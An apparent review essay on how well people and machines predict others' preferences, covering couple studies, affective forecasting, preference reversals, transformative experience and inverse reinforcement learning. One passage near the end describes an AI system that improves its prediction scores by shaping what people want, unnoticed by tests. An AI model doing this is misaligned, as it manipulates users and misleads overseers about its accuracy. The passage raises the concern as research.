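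People predicted their long-term partners' preferences almost exactly as accurately as a rule that makes the same predictions for everyone. They also overestimated how many of their predictions were correct by about 50%.

The comparison is a little unfair to the couples, because the researchers worked out the most common rating from everybody's answers, which the participants had never seen. When participants later predicted the ratings of an average person of their partner's age and sex, younger participants named the most common rating for only 33% of the items. Yet they predicted their own partners' ratings correctly 42% of the time, so they must have known something about their partners as individuals. Accuracy was also limited by how consistent the ratings were, since people who rated the items again six to eight weeks later gave the same rating only 53% of the time.

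The older couples were less accurate than the younger ones, predicting 36.5% of ratings correctly, even though their age group was more predictable. Always guessing the most common rating among older people would have been right 44% of the time. The older participants seem to have projected their own preferences onto their partners too much. When partners disagreed about an item, older participants gave their own rating as their prediction 48% of the time, compared with 37% for younger participants.

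*Accuracy of Food Preference Predictions in Couples* (Scheibehenne, Mata and Richter, 2018) instead found that predictions improved with the length of the relationship, in a much larger and more representative sample of 1,427 couples in Germany. The improvement was small, with thirty extra years reducing the average error by only 0.15 points on a seven-point scale. The foods were familiar ones such as honey, peanuts and tofu sausage. Couples may well learn about foods they often eat together without getting better at predicting reactions to unusual ones, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to establish this.

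In the German study, people also predicted strong preferences more accurately than weak ones, and common preferences more accurately than unusual ones. Dislike of scorpions is strong and common, so it is easier to predict. The researchers note that if both partners tend to give high numbers, their answers will look more accurate than their knowledge of each other warrants, a problem Cronbach first raised.

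### When knowing someone makes prediction worse

Extra knowledge of a person can even make an observer's predictions less accurate. Lerouge and Warlop (2006), in *Why It Is So Hard to Predict Our Partner's Product Preferences*, had people predict what their partner would think of products they hadn't discussed. According to CBS News, the couples had been together for more than two years on average, and the products were bedroom furniture. Half of the participants knew they were predicting their partner's tastes. The other half were also predicting their partner's tastes, but thought they were a stranger's.

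Participants were also told what the person thought of some of the products. Those who believed the person was a stranger made better use of this feedback. Both groups were in fact predicting their own partners' tastes, so the difference must have come from whom they thought they were predicting.

Lerouge and Warlop's results pointed to memory rather than the two obvious explanations they considered, that people project too much onto their partners and that they lack information about the products. People took in the feedback, but when making predictions they relied on what they already believed about their partner, which was less relevant to bedroom furniture. A woman who thinks of her husband as a traditional man may keep predicting that he will like heavy oak wardrobes, even after learning that he dislikes two of them.

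This is a particular problem for generative theory of mind because an observer has to derive a new preference from something she already believes about the target, and the belief that comes to mind most easily may not be the relevant one.

### Asking a stranger

An observer can ask someone who has already had the experience, instead of predicting the target's reaction from what she knows about the target. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues tested this in 2009, though they had people predict their own reactions rather than another person's.

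In the first experiment, described in National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, 33 female students each went on a five-minute speed date with one of eight men. Before the date, some women saw the man's photograph and a profile he had written. Others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. The women who saw the other woman's report predicted their own enjoyment more accurately, with an average error 49% smaller, according to Time.

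In the second experiment, 88 students each wrote a story, believing that someone would use it to assign them one of three personality types. Half read full descriptions of the types and predicted how they would feel about each. The other half learned only how another student had felt on being assigned the least flattering type. The researchers then assigned everyone that type, whose description included the claim that such people's long-term relationships usually end because the partner finds someone better. Students who knew another student's reaction predicted their own with 63% less error than those who had read the descriptions.

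Contrary to this result, three-quarters of the women thought they would have predicted their date better from the profile and photograph, and 84% thought the same about future dates.

Gilbert's explanation is that people imagine future events badly but react to them similarly. He says an alien who learned one person's likes and dislikes would know a great deal about the whole species. In Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy*, he predicts that if two random people ranked every possible human experience from best to worst, their lists would overlap by 99%. He accepts that a stranger's report is of little use where reactions vary widely, as they do to favourite numbers.

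His 99% is a guess, and even if it were correct, it would mostly reflect easy comparisons, such as between a warm bed and a broken leg. Two people could agree on nearly all of those and still disagree about children, religion and where to live. But the experiments show that general knowledge can be more accurate than imagination in cases less obvious than the scorpion. *Predicting what we will like* (Eggleston, Wilson and colleagues, 2015) adds that a stranger's report can be as good a guide as a friend's, although people expect the friend's to be better.

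If the women could not predict from a profile how much they would enjoy a date, an observer who predicted their enjoyment by imagining herself in their place would probably make the same mistakes. She would do better to ask someone else who had been on the date, but this is impossible when nobody has had the experience.

### Overestimating what others will pay or enjoy

Some mistakes tend to go in the same direction. In *Overestimating Others' Willingness to Pay*, Frederick (2012) asked people what they would pay for various goods and what they thought others would pay. In one experiment, 35 students at MIT bid on ten products and overestimated the median bid by 43% on average, according to PLANADVISER's *How Much Would You Pay For That?*. A news report on the research, *From teddy bears to iPhones, we overestimate what others will pay* (2011), gives an average of 40% across groups that included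 business students, an online sample of Americans and people picnicking in Boston.

The cause of this bias is unclear. Frederick's participants did not generally think that others would like the products more than they did, so they weren't just exaggerating other people's enthusiasm. They also didn't overestimate the prices at which others would sell. The bias disappeared when people exchanged pencil sharpening, rather than money, for the products. This suggested to Frederick that many people fail to appreciate how others feel about spending money. If so, participants who thought that spending hurt them more than it hurt other people should have shown a larger bias, but they did not.

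Minah Jung, Alice Moon and Leif Nelson proposed a broader explanation in 2020, after twelve studies in which people overestimated both how much others would enjoy things and how much they would pay. A person deciding whether to go to an evening concert considers the music, the journey home and the early start the next day. When predicting what someone else thinks of the concert, the same person tends to overlook the drawbacks. Roberto (2020), in a blog post for managers, writes that people ignore the complex weighing of positives and negatives behind most preferences and end up predicting a simpler, more intense preference.

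With made-up numbers, someone might value the music at 20, the journey at −8 and the early start at −7, for a total of +5. An observer who thinks only of the music predicts +20, which is too high but has the right sign. If the journey were −15 instead, the total would be −2, and the observer would still predict enthusiasm even though the person would rather stay at home.

Jung and colleagues found several signs of this. People also exaggerated how much others would dislike unpleasant experiences, as we would expect if they overlook any compensating benefits. The bias was smaller for experiences with no obvious drawbacks, and when the researchers prompted people to consider the whole range of others' preferences. Participants thought that someone who paid the same as they did would enjoy the experience more, which implies that others need more enjoyment to justify a given price. But they also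 thought that someone who enjoyed it equally would pay more, which implies the opposite.

This account applies to de Font-Reaulx's formula. An observer can know everything needed to predict a preference and still get it wrong by leaving out the less obvious consequences. But when something is new, the target may overlook the same consequences, and the prediction could then still be correct.

### Assuming that tastes are narrow

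Kate Barasz, Tami Kim and Leslie John identified a different mistake in 2016. People say that they like both quiet lake holidays and stylish city breaks, or both serious documentaries and thrillers. But when they learn that someone else likes one option in such a pair, they tend to predict that the person will dislike the other.

This reasoning is partly sensible, because someone who enjoys one documentary will probably enjoy another. But it doesn't follow that she dislikes thrillers. Under the learning formula that Frolichs and colleagues tested, learning that she likes one item should not change the estimate of how much she likes an uncorrelated item. Barasz and colleagues' participants lowered that estimate, as if liking one item meant disliking items that differ from it.

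The researchers attribute this to a belief that other people's tastes are narrow and uniform. It also affected predictions of choices. People would often choose a very different item for themselves if it was better than a more similar one, but they didn't expect others to do the same, even when they could earn money for a correct prediction.

Inverse decision-making, or inferring preferences from choices, can easily lead an observer to assume that people dislike whatever they didn't choose. If someone chooses a documentary over a thriller, the observer has some evidence that she prefers the documentary, but she may like the thriller almost as much. If no thriller was on offer, the observer has even less reason to conclude that she dislikes thrillers.

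### Predicting someone in a different state

People also misjudge others who are hungrier, more frightened or more attached to something than they are. Leaf Van Boven and George Loewenstein tested this in 2003 by asking people at a university gym to imagine hikers lost in the woods without food or water. Those who had just exercised were more likely than those about to exercise to predict that thirst would bother the hikers more than hunger.

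The explanation is that the observer imagines how she would feel in the hikers' place and uses that feeling to predict theirs. Her present thirst makes the imagined thirst seem worse, and the error in predicting her own reaction becomes an error in predicting someone else's, as simulation theory implies. The hikers were imaginary, so nobody can say which group predicted more accurately. But a gym visitor's own thirst is not evidence about the hikers, so it should not have changed her answer.

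Van Boven, Loewenstein and David Dunning had earlier proposed a similar explanation for misjudgments in haggling. People who had just received an item overestimated how much buyers would pay for it, perhaps because they had become attached to it and could not imagine seeing it without that attachment.

The evidence from haggling is weaker than it looks, because Frederick found that people overestimate what others will pay even when they don't own the item. In a coffee mug experiment by Didem Kurt and Jeffrey Inman, reported by PsyPost, buyers overestimated other buyers' average offer by more than 20%. Those buyers were in the same position as the people they were predicting, so a difference in attachment can't explain their mistake. The gym experiment doesn't have this problem because it didn't involve money.

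### How novel were the outcomes?

Few of these studies asked for predictions about anything very new. The table compares them using the four grades of novelty, from 1 (a new item of a familiar kind) to 4 (an outcome no one has encountered before).

| Study | What people predicted | Grade | What counted as the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shalowitz and colleagues, and the stroke and dementia research | Treatment choices in serious illness | Mostly 3 | What the patient said about a hypothetical situation |
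| Scheibehenne and colleagues, uncommon items | A partner's ratings of dishes, films and kitchens | 1 and 2 | The partner's rating of a picture and description |
| Scheibehenne and colleagues, German sample | A partner's ratings of common foods | Not novel | The partner's rating |
| Lerouge and Warlop | A partner's opinion of furniture | 1 | The partner's opinion |
| Gilbert and colleagues | Their own reaction to a date or a personality label | 1 | Their reaction afterwards |
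| Frederick | What others would pay for goods | Mostly 1, some 4 | What others bid or said they would pay |
| Kurt and Inman | What others would offer or ask for a mug | 1 | Others' offers and asking prices |
| Jung and colleagues | What others would pay and enjoy | Mostly 1 | Others' own answers |
| Barasz and colleagues | Others' tastes in things such as holidays and films | 1 | Others' ratings and choices |
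| Van Boven and Loewenstein | The feelings of lost hikers | 3 | None, since the hikers were imaginary |

Only Gilbert and colleagues compared predictions with how people felt after the new thing had happened. In the other studies, targets often answered from a description or a photograph, so their answers were predictions too.

Frederick came closest to testing predictions about an outcome without precedent. Participants also overestimated what others would pay for imaginary goods, such as a magic pill that would let people speak French, which shows that the bias doesn't depend on knowing the market price. But participants predicted a typical person's price for something attractive, so the experiment can't show whether an observer could pick out the people who would refuse such a pill.

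The closest evidence on predictions about a particular person is a 1986 study by Harry Davis, Stephen Hoch and Easton Ragsdale, in which husbands and wives predicted each other's preferences for new product concepts. Scheibehenne and colleagues give the study's correlation between predicted and actual preferences as 0.27. Hoch found a correlation of 0.51 for spouses in a separate study of attitudes, interests and purchases. The lower figure may mean that preferences for new products are harder to predict, but the two studies asked different questions. New product concepts are also usually variations on things people already buy.

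None of these studies tests whether someone can predict a particular person's reaction to a radically new outcome, which is the case that matters most to de Font-Reaulx. Researchers could ask people whether a friend would take a drug that removes the need for sleep, and then ask the friend. Matching answers would show that people can predict what a friend says about the drug now, but the friend might feel differently after a month without sleep.

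## Does a preference exist before the person has considered the outcome?

When people predict whether a friend would take a drug that removes the need for sleep, they assume that the friend already has a preference about it. Researchers disagree about whether people have preferences about outcomes they have never considered.

De Font-Reaulx's account requires a preference to exist before the person considers the outcome or is asked about it, because it treats preferences as dispositions. *The Synthesis of Preference* (Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift, 2008) gives the example of a child who has never eaten chocolate. She may already be disposed to like sweet foods, which shows when she first tastes chocolate and broccoli and prefers the chocolate. An observer who knew about her sweet tooth could have predicted this preference.

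On the rival view, people often form a preference only when asked, and how they are asked affects the result. According to *The Construction of Preference*, people's answers depend on how a problem is described and how they have to reply. The friend might welcome a drug that "frees you from sleep" and refuse one that "stops you from ever sleeping again". If so, an observer has nothing definite to predict until someone has worded the question.

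### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The classic evidence for constructed preferences comes from the psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They asked people about pairs of bets like this one:

| | If you win | If you lose | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of gaining $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | +$3.95 |
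| Long shot | 33% chance of gaining $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | +$3.94 |

In the first experiment, 173 students said whether they would rather play a safe bet or a long shot in each of six pairs, with no real money involved. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it, but 127 of the students (73%) put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

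In 42.5% of cases, a student chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher, while a student did the opposite in only 3.1%. Careless mistakes would probably have been more evenly split between the two. The students rated their preferences as fairly strong, averaging 2.94 on a scale from 1 to 4, and the ratings were just as high for the choices they later contradicted. This suggests that they weren't indifferent and choosing at random.

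Another 14 students played for real money, and 11 of them contradicted themselves in the same way. Lichtenstein and Slovic explained to some of them how a trader could exploit this. The student buys the long shot at the price he set for it, swaps it for the safe bet he would rather play, and sells the safe bet back at the lower price he set for that. He then has no bet and less money, and the trader can repeat the cycle. Of the 11 students, six changed some answers after a little persuasion and three only after hearing about the trader. The other two refused to change anything.

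Lichtenstein and Slovic think people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and don't reduce it enough to account for the poor odds. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. Their second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supports this. The relative size of the prizes affected which bet students priced higher but not which one they chose, while the possible losses affected their choices but not their prices.

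In a published interview excerpt, Lichtenstein and Slovic question a student who chose the safer of two bets all three times but always priced the long shot higher, at 500, 650 and 550 points against 400 for the safer bet. Later research reported in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* also found that people's answers are very regular within each kind of task, but that choosing and pricing seem to involve very different mental processes. Someone who knew this student well could have predicted all his answers, but only if they knew whether he was choosing or pricing. There may have been no further fact about which bet he really preferred.

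### Reasons for choices people didn't make

People can also be wrong about what they have just chosen. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. After some choices, the experimenter handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. For three of the pairs, he used sleight of hand to give them the rejected photograph instead.

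Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% even counting people who said afterwards that they had noticed something. When they didn't notice a swap, they explained the choice they hadn't made as confidently and in as much detail as they explained their real choices. Someone who had picked a blonde woman might say he had chosen the dark-haired woman in the photograph for her dark hair. The researchers called this choice blindness. Hall (2010) found in a similar experiment with jam and tea that people noticed at most a third of the swaps overall, and at most half even when the tastes were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

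The participants may still have had a preference when they chose, despite these results. A slight preference between two strangers' faces is easy to forget, and people would presumably notice a swap if their preference were strong, as between a kitten and a scorpion. But the results do make people's stated reasons less trustworthy, which is a problem for an observer who wants to derive new preferences from them. In a laddering interview, for example, a person could make up a fluent explanation on the spot for why she wants to lose weight. An observer should have more confidence in a stated reason if it also fits other things the person has done.

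### What defenders of stable preferences reply

The marketing researcher Itamar Simonson argued in 2008 that psychologists had exaggerated how much people construct their preferences, partly because they designed experiments to produce the effect. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiments, for instance, the two bets in each pair had nearly the same average payoff, so neither was clearly better. Kivetz and colleagues largely agree with Simonson, though they think construction also matters outside the laboratory.

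Kivetz and colleagues want to combine the two views, and they cite a model that Amos Tversky and Simonson proposed in 1993:

V(*x*, *S*) = v(*x*) + θ × g(*x*, *S*)

Here v(*x*) is what option *x* is worth to someone regardless of context, g(*x*, *S*) is the effect of the set of options *S* containing *x*, and θ is the weight given to that effect. Suppose the context can raise or lower an option's value by up to 5 points. It can then reverse someone's preference between two flats worth 50 and 53 to her, but it can't make her prefer a bedroom with a scorpion in it, worth −200, to an ordinary one worth 50.

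They also argue that people's stable preferences are often more general than their preferences for particular products. Before Nintendo released the Wii, a games console with a motion-sensitive remote, nobody could have wanted that remote. But many people may already have wanted games that felt lifelike. An observer who knew this could have predicted that they would like the remote, much as de Font-Reaulx predicts the cousin's dislike of scorpions from the cousin's concern for his own health.

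Kivetz and colleagues admit that it is hard to test whether a particular choice came from a disposition like this or from the circumstances. *Preference construction and preference stability*, a reply to Simonson, objects that his idea of an "inherent" preference is unclear, and argues that constructed preferences can still be stable. If someone works out the same answer from the same concerns every time, it makes little difference to an observer whether she had the answer stored beforehand. The prediction about the cousin is safe even if he has no stored opinion about scorpions, as long as he would reach the same judgement however he was asked.

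Some constructed preferences don't last. Simon (2008) suggests that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand and aren't bound by them in later decisions. If so, an observer shouldn't rely much on a single recent choice between similar options.

### Mistaken predictions about oneself

If a preference is how someone would judge an outcome on encountering it, then asking them in advance yields only their prediction of that judgement. Wilson and Gilbert (2005), in *Affective Forecasting*, review studies in which people predicted how they would feel after an event. People are generally good at predicting whether an event will be pleasant, but they tend to overestimate how strongly they will feel about it and for how long. For example, college students expected that being assigned to a desirable or undesirable dormitory would greatly affect their happiness a year later, but by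 then the two groups were almost equally happy.

Part of the explanation is that people think about the event and forget everything else that will be going on. A football fan imagining how he will feel after a big win leaves out the deadline at work and the car that needs fixing. People also fail to anticipate how quickly they will explain away a disappointment. *Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) demonstrated this in six studies. In research that Wilson and Gilbert describe, people who failed to get a desirable job hadn't expected it to matter whether a single interviewer or a team turned them down, but ten minutes later they were less upset if it was a single interviewer, who is easier to dismiss as a jerk.

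Other psychologists dispute how large the impact bias is. A person asked how she will feel after an election may predict how she will feel *about* the election. If researchers later ask how she feels in general, her prediction will look exaggerated even if it was accurate. In *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) respond to Wilson and Gilbert's defence of the bias.

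An observer therefore has to decide whether to predict what a friend will say about an outcome in advance or how she will feel once it has happened. The observer should include the friend's likely mistakes about herself in the first prediction and try to correct for them in the second. De Font-Reaulx's definition refers to the later judgement, without specifying how much later. Someone who needs an ostomy bag, a pouch that collects waste through an opening in the abdomen, might hate it in the first week and hardly think about it a year later.

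### Experiences that change what a person wants

In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that can change what a person cares about. Her best-known example is having a first child. She argues that people can't know what being a parent will be like for them until they have a child, and that having one may change the preferences by which they would judge it. They therefore can't decide rationally by imagining life as a parent and asking how much they would like it.

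Suppose a woman's ratings would be as follows:

| | Life with a child | Life without a child |
|---|---|---|
| As she is now | 4 | 6 |
| After becoming a parent | 9 | 3 |

She prefers not to have a child, and if she has one she will be glad she did. An observer could predict all four numbers correctly and still not know which row to call her preference. She would rate life with a child at 9 once she encountered it, and she rates the childless life she has already encountered at 6. De Font-Reaulx's definition therefore implies, oddly, that she already prefers to have a child, although she sincerely says she doesn't want one. The comparison also combines a parent's ratings with a non-parent's, and the two may not use the numbers in the same way.

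Paul suggests that people can instead base such a decision on whether they want to find out what the new life would be like. Some of her critics reply that people can learn a lot from others who have had the experience, as the women did before their speed dates. Learning from other parents would help an observer predict how the woman will feel as a parent. But it wouldn't settle whether her present or future preferences should count, so the observer has to say which ones they are predicting.

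### The limit on accuracy

Even when someone's preferences aren't changing, she may not give the same answer every time. Suppose that a target gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time. If someone asks her twice, her answers agree when both are usual or both are unusual:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

An observer who always predicts her usual answer is right 90% of the time, even though her own two answers agree only 82% of the time. Her agreement with herself is lower because either of her answers can be the unusual one, while the observer's prediction never varies.

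More generally, if *q* is the chance that she gives her usual answer and *a* is how often two of her answers agree, then

*a* = *q*² + (1 − *q*)², and so *q* = [1 + √(2*a* − 1)] / 2

If *a* = 0.82, then *q* = 0.90. Researchers can therefore estimate the limit on accuracy by asking people the same questions twice, but only under several assumptions.

The two answers must be independent, apart from the preference they share. If the person remembers her first answer and repeats it, she will seem more predictable than she is. Her preference must also stay the same between the two occasions, because a change would make her seem less predictable than she was on either one.

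The calculation also assumes that she is equally consistent on every question. Suppose instead that she always gives the same answer to 64% of the questions and answers the rest as if tossing a coin. Her repeated answers still agree 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 82% of the time, but now the best possible observer is also right only 82% of the time. If nobody knows how her inconsistency is spread across the questions, the limit on an observer's accuracy could be anywhere from 82% to 90%.

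Finally, the observer must be unable to tell when the person will depart from her usual answer. The student who chose the safer bet but priced the long shot higher breaks this assumption. His choices would never agree with his prices, yet an observer who knew whether he was about to choose or set a price could predict his answer correctly every time. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model in which each student had one true preference and made random errors when choosing and when pricing, and rejected it because it couldn't account for the results.

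The same reasoning applies to the study of couples by Scheibehenne, Mata and Todd. When people in that study rated an item again some weeks later, they gave the same rating 53% of the time. With four possible ratings, and otherwise similar assumptions, the limit on a partner's accuracy is somewhere between 53% and 71%. Partners were right only about 40% of the time, so inconsistent ratings can't account for all of their mistakes.

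### Should an observer correct a false belief?

De Font-Reaulx describes a smoker who thinks smoking is nearly harmless and wouldn't want to smoke if he knew the truth. An observer could predict either his actual preference or the one he would have with true beliefs, often called his informed preference.

De Font-Reaulx's formula can give both the man's current preference and his informed one. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that he gets 10 points of pleasure from smoking, rates a serious illness at −500, and believes that smoking raises his risk by one percentage point. Smoking is then worth 10 − 500 × 0.01 = +5 to him. If it really raises the risk by 20 points, replacing his belief with the true figure gives 10 − 500 × 0.20 = −90. A statistical method that predicts his choices from those of similar smokers would have more difficulty with the informed preference, because many of those smokers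 may share his mistake.

Someone who wants to know whether a person will buy cigarettes should predict that person's actual preference. It is less obvious which preference to act on when helping the person, and de Font-Reaulx refers to two philosophers on such problems. Bernard Williams imagined a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix tonic with petrol, which he mistakes for gin. Hardly anyone would think that passing him the petrol would help him. Peter Railton argued that what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of that person would want for his actual self.

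The smoker is a harder case than the man with the petrol, because some people know the risks and smoke anyway. An observer who assumes he would stop may be attributing their own preferences to him. The simplest check is to tell him the facts and see what he does, though this isn't possible with a patient in a coma.

It is also unclear how much information an informed person should have. Many ordinary preferences depend on people's mistakes about their own feelings. Wilson and Gilbert describe a study in which most people refused a gamble with an even chance of winning $5 or losing $3. The participants expected a loss to affect them more than a win, but it didn't. Perhaps an observer should correct that belief as well as beliefs about lung disease. But if being fully informed includes knowing what parenthood is like, the woman in Paul's example would have to become a parent, or something close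 to one, before anyone could say what her informed preference was.

### Preferences that come from values and reasons

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from their values and reasons. They think an observer who doesn't know why someone prefers one option to another is unlikely to predict that person's preferences about new options in a way the person would endorse.

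De Font-Reaulx also explains people's preferences, but by their other preferences and their beliefs about cause and effect. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that an observer has to understand the concepts people use to evaluate things, such as honesty, beauty and health. Suppose a woman wants to be honest, and a friend shows her his novel, which she thinks is terrible. To predict whether she would rather tell him so or keep quiet, an observer has to know whether she regards keeping quiet as dishonest, and her beliefs about what would happen next don't settle that.

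One model divides a decision into three stages, called Evaluate, Commensurate and Decide. The person judges each option separately by each of her values. She then weighs these judgements against each other, as far as she can, and finally acts on the result. The model doesn't require people to go through all three stages every time, since they often act from habit.

The model could explain how stable values lead to unstable preferences. A student might judge the odds and the prizes of two bets the same way on both occasions, but give the prizes more weight when he has to name a price. An observer would then need to know both what the student values and how the situation affects the weight he gives to the odds and the prizes.

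The model also allows for cases where a person can't weigh her values against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone might prefer neither option without finding them equally good. If they were equally good, adding £100 to one of them should decide the matter, and it probably wouldn't. De Font-Reaulx's formula gives every outcome a single number, so it always yields a preference or an exact tie. The correct prediction for this person may be that she has no preference yet, even though she would pick a country if she had to choose.

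*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) takes up this criticism and says that current methods of training language models on people's preferences treat those preferences as homogeneous and static. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) considers the case where the observer is an AI system that talks to the target. If people form their preferences partly in conversation with the system, the system helps produce the answers its designers use to judge it. Its predictions could then become more accurate because it changed what people want, and a test that only compares predictions with answers would not reveal this.

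## Why can a machine not read preferences off behaviour alone?

A system that only watches a person can't talk her into new preferences, but it has to infer her preferences from her behaviour. The usual method is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which scores every situation or action, and a program learns to act in ways that earn a high total score. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make that behaviour sensible.

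If a woman walks past two cafés every day to reach a third, for example, the program may infer that the third is worth the extra walk to her. This is inverse decision-making applied to whole sequences of actions. The program needs a model of the environment, which describes what each action leads to, and a behavioural model, which describes how a person's wants lead to her actions. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), most behavioural models assume that people do what is best for them apart from random slips. The logit rule from the experiments with sweets is one way to express this assumption.

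A machine could instead copy what people do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain that researchers often prefer to learn the reward function because a machine may have to outperform people or work in a new environment. The second reason applies to predicting preferences about novel outcomes. A program can't use a list of the woman's past walks to predict where she would go in a town she has never visited, but it can if it has a model of what she likes in a café.

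### Anchovies or tuna

De Font-Reaulx describes a shopper, Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from the shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains tuna. This is an example of underdetermination, where many different sets of preferences and beliefs fit the same behaviour.

Background information can help an observer tell a preference from a mistake. Suppose that people who like anchovies pick up a can on 20% of their visits to the shop, and that people who don't like them pick one up by mistake on 1%. If an observer thought there was a 50% chance that Ben liked anchovies, seeing him pick up a can raises it to 95%. But if the observer had good reason to think the chance was 1%, it rises to only 17%, and a mistake is the better explanation. De Font-Reaulx credits Bayesian models of theory of mind with progress on the problem because they can use such information.

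The information has to come from somewhere, though. Perhaps the observer once saw Ben leave anchovies on his plate and assumed that people tend to leave food they dislike. Armstrong and Mindermann's result concerns a machine that starts without any such assumptions.

Some ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for instance, does not change which action is best. Other ambiguity disappears when a program observes someone in more environments, such as a shop where nobody could confuse the two cans. Armstrong and Mindermann identify a third kind that can remain even after a machine has observed everything there is to observe.

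### Five explanations of the same behaviour

Their 2018 NeurIPS paper makes the machine's task as easy as possible by giving it what the person would do in every situation. The machine only has to divide this behaviour into a reward function, *R*, which represents what she wants, and a planner, *p*, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. An explanation fits if *p*(*R*) equals the observed behaviour.

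Every reward function fits the observed behaviour, because for any reward function *R* there is a planner that ignores *R* and always produces that behaviour. A machine that tries to help therefore has no safe course of action. Whatever it does, there is some reward function under which its shortfall from the best result is at least half the largest possible shortfall.

The natural remedy is Occam's razor, a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Here are five explanations for everything Miriam does, including her yearly flu vaccination:

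| What Miriam wants | How she chooses | What a machine serving those wants would do |
|---|---|---|
| Good health and other ordinary things | Sensibly, with ordinary human mistakes | Help her avoid the flu |
| The exact opposite of all those things | She reverses her wants, then chooses as in the first row | Try to give her the flu |
| Nothing | She follows a fixed rule that lists what to do in each situation | Anything |
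| To do whatever the rule lists | Perfectly | Keep her doing what she does, mistakes included |
| To avoid doing what the rule lists | As badly as possible | Stop her doing what she does |

The last three rows are among the simplest explanations that fit Miriam's behaviour. In the shortest program for any such explanation, running the planner on the reward function produces her behaviour, and a few extra lines of code can turn that behaviour into any of the three. For the fourth row, the extra lines would score an action 1 if the rule lists it and 0 otherwise. So none of the three can be much longer than the shortest explanation. A few lines can also turn the first row into the second, so the second is about as simple as the first.

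These proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one that can express the extra steps briefly. "Reasonable" has no agreed definition, and somebody could design a language in which the first row takes a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider other measures of simplicity. Looking for simple wants alone doesn't help, because the simplest option is to want nothing, and neither does looking for a simple planner alone, because the planners in the last two rows are very simple.

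Explanations that are "about as simple" as each other can still differ slightly in length, and small differences can matter. The usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so a ten-bit difference would make the shorter explanation about a thousand times as probable as the longer one. But the choice of programming language could determine which of the first two rows is shorter, and that choice is no evidence about Miriam.

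### The part without a proof

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the right explanation is considerably more complex than the simplest ones. One of their arguments is that it has to include exact information about biases. They cite research in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and ask why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also point out that people disagree about which choices are irrational, and that nobody has found a simple way to separate wants from mistakes despite centuries of trying.

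These arguments show that the right explanation is complicated, but Miriam's behaviour is complicated too. The shortest program that reproduces her behaviour might simulate her actual wants and biases. If so, the right explanation would need to add little or nothing to that program. A defender of the conjecture can answer that the shortest program for a human brain may not divide neatly into wants and planning, so someone would still have to decide which parts count as wants.

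Even if the conjecture is false, the second row is still about as simple as the first. A machine could exclude the second row by assuming that people mostly act in their own interests. It would then need further assumptions to exclude mixtures, such as Miriam having ordinary wants at home and following a fixed rule everywhere else. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a few will be enough.

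Looking inside a person's head might reduce the number of explanations that fit their behaviour. In the paper's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and stays in with a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. She may want the money and be relying on the odds. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds that pair. If Alice were a computer program, a reader could check whether she calculates from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, if the labels in the program mean what they appear to mean. Brains don't have labels, so researchers would first have to work out what each part represents.

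### Teaching a machine how people err

Researchers often build particular human mistakes into the behavioural model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and temptation. It represents temptation by hyperbolic discounting, which in its simplest form divides the value of a reward by one plus the delay in days. A person offered $100 now or $110 tomorrow values them at 100 and 55, so she takes the $100. If the same amounts are 30 and 31 days away, she values them at about 3.2 and 3.4, so she plans to wait for the $110, but on day 30 she changes her mind and takes the $100.

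Their program is given the route of a character walking around a small map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. In one episode, she heads for the café by the shortest route but goes into a donut store on the way. A program that treated every departure from the best route as a random slip could not easily explain this, because the other branch was slightly closer to her starting point. The researchers' program calculates how probable many combinations of tastes, beliefs and susceptibility to temptation are, given the route.

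People's explanations depended on what they knew about her. One group of 120 participants knew that she was familiar with the area and had seen evidence that she preferred the café. They rated explanations about giving in to temptation highest or, for a character who took a detour, explanations about avoiding it. Another 71 participants, who didn't have this information, wrote their own explanations and mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often. Some suggested that she hadn't known about the nearer branch. The program's three best explanations for each route were the same as theirs.

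In a final test, the character ate donuts twice and went to the café once. A program without temptation in its model infers that she prefers donuts. The researchers' program gave a 59% probability that she prefers the café, and 27 of 50 participants (54%) thought she did. That is too close to an even split to show what most people would think, but it suggests that many people don't simply count choices.

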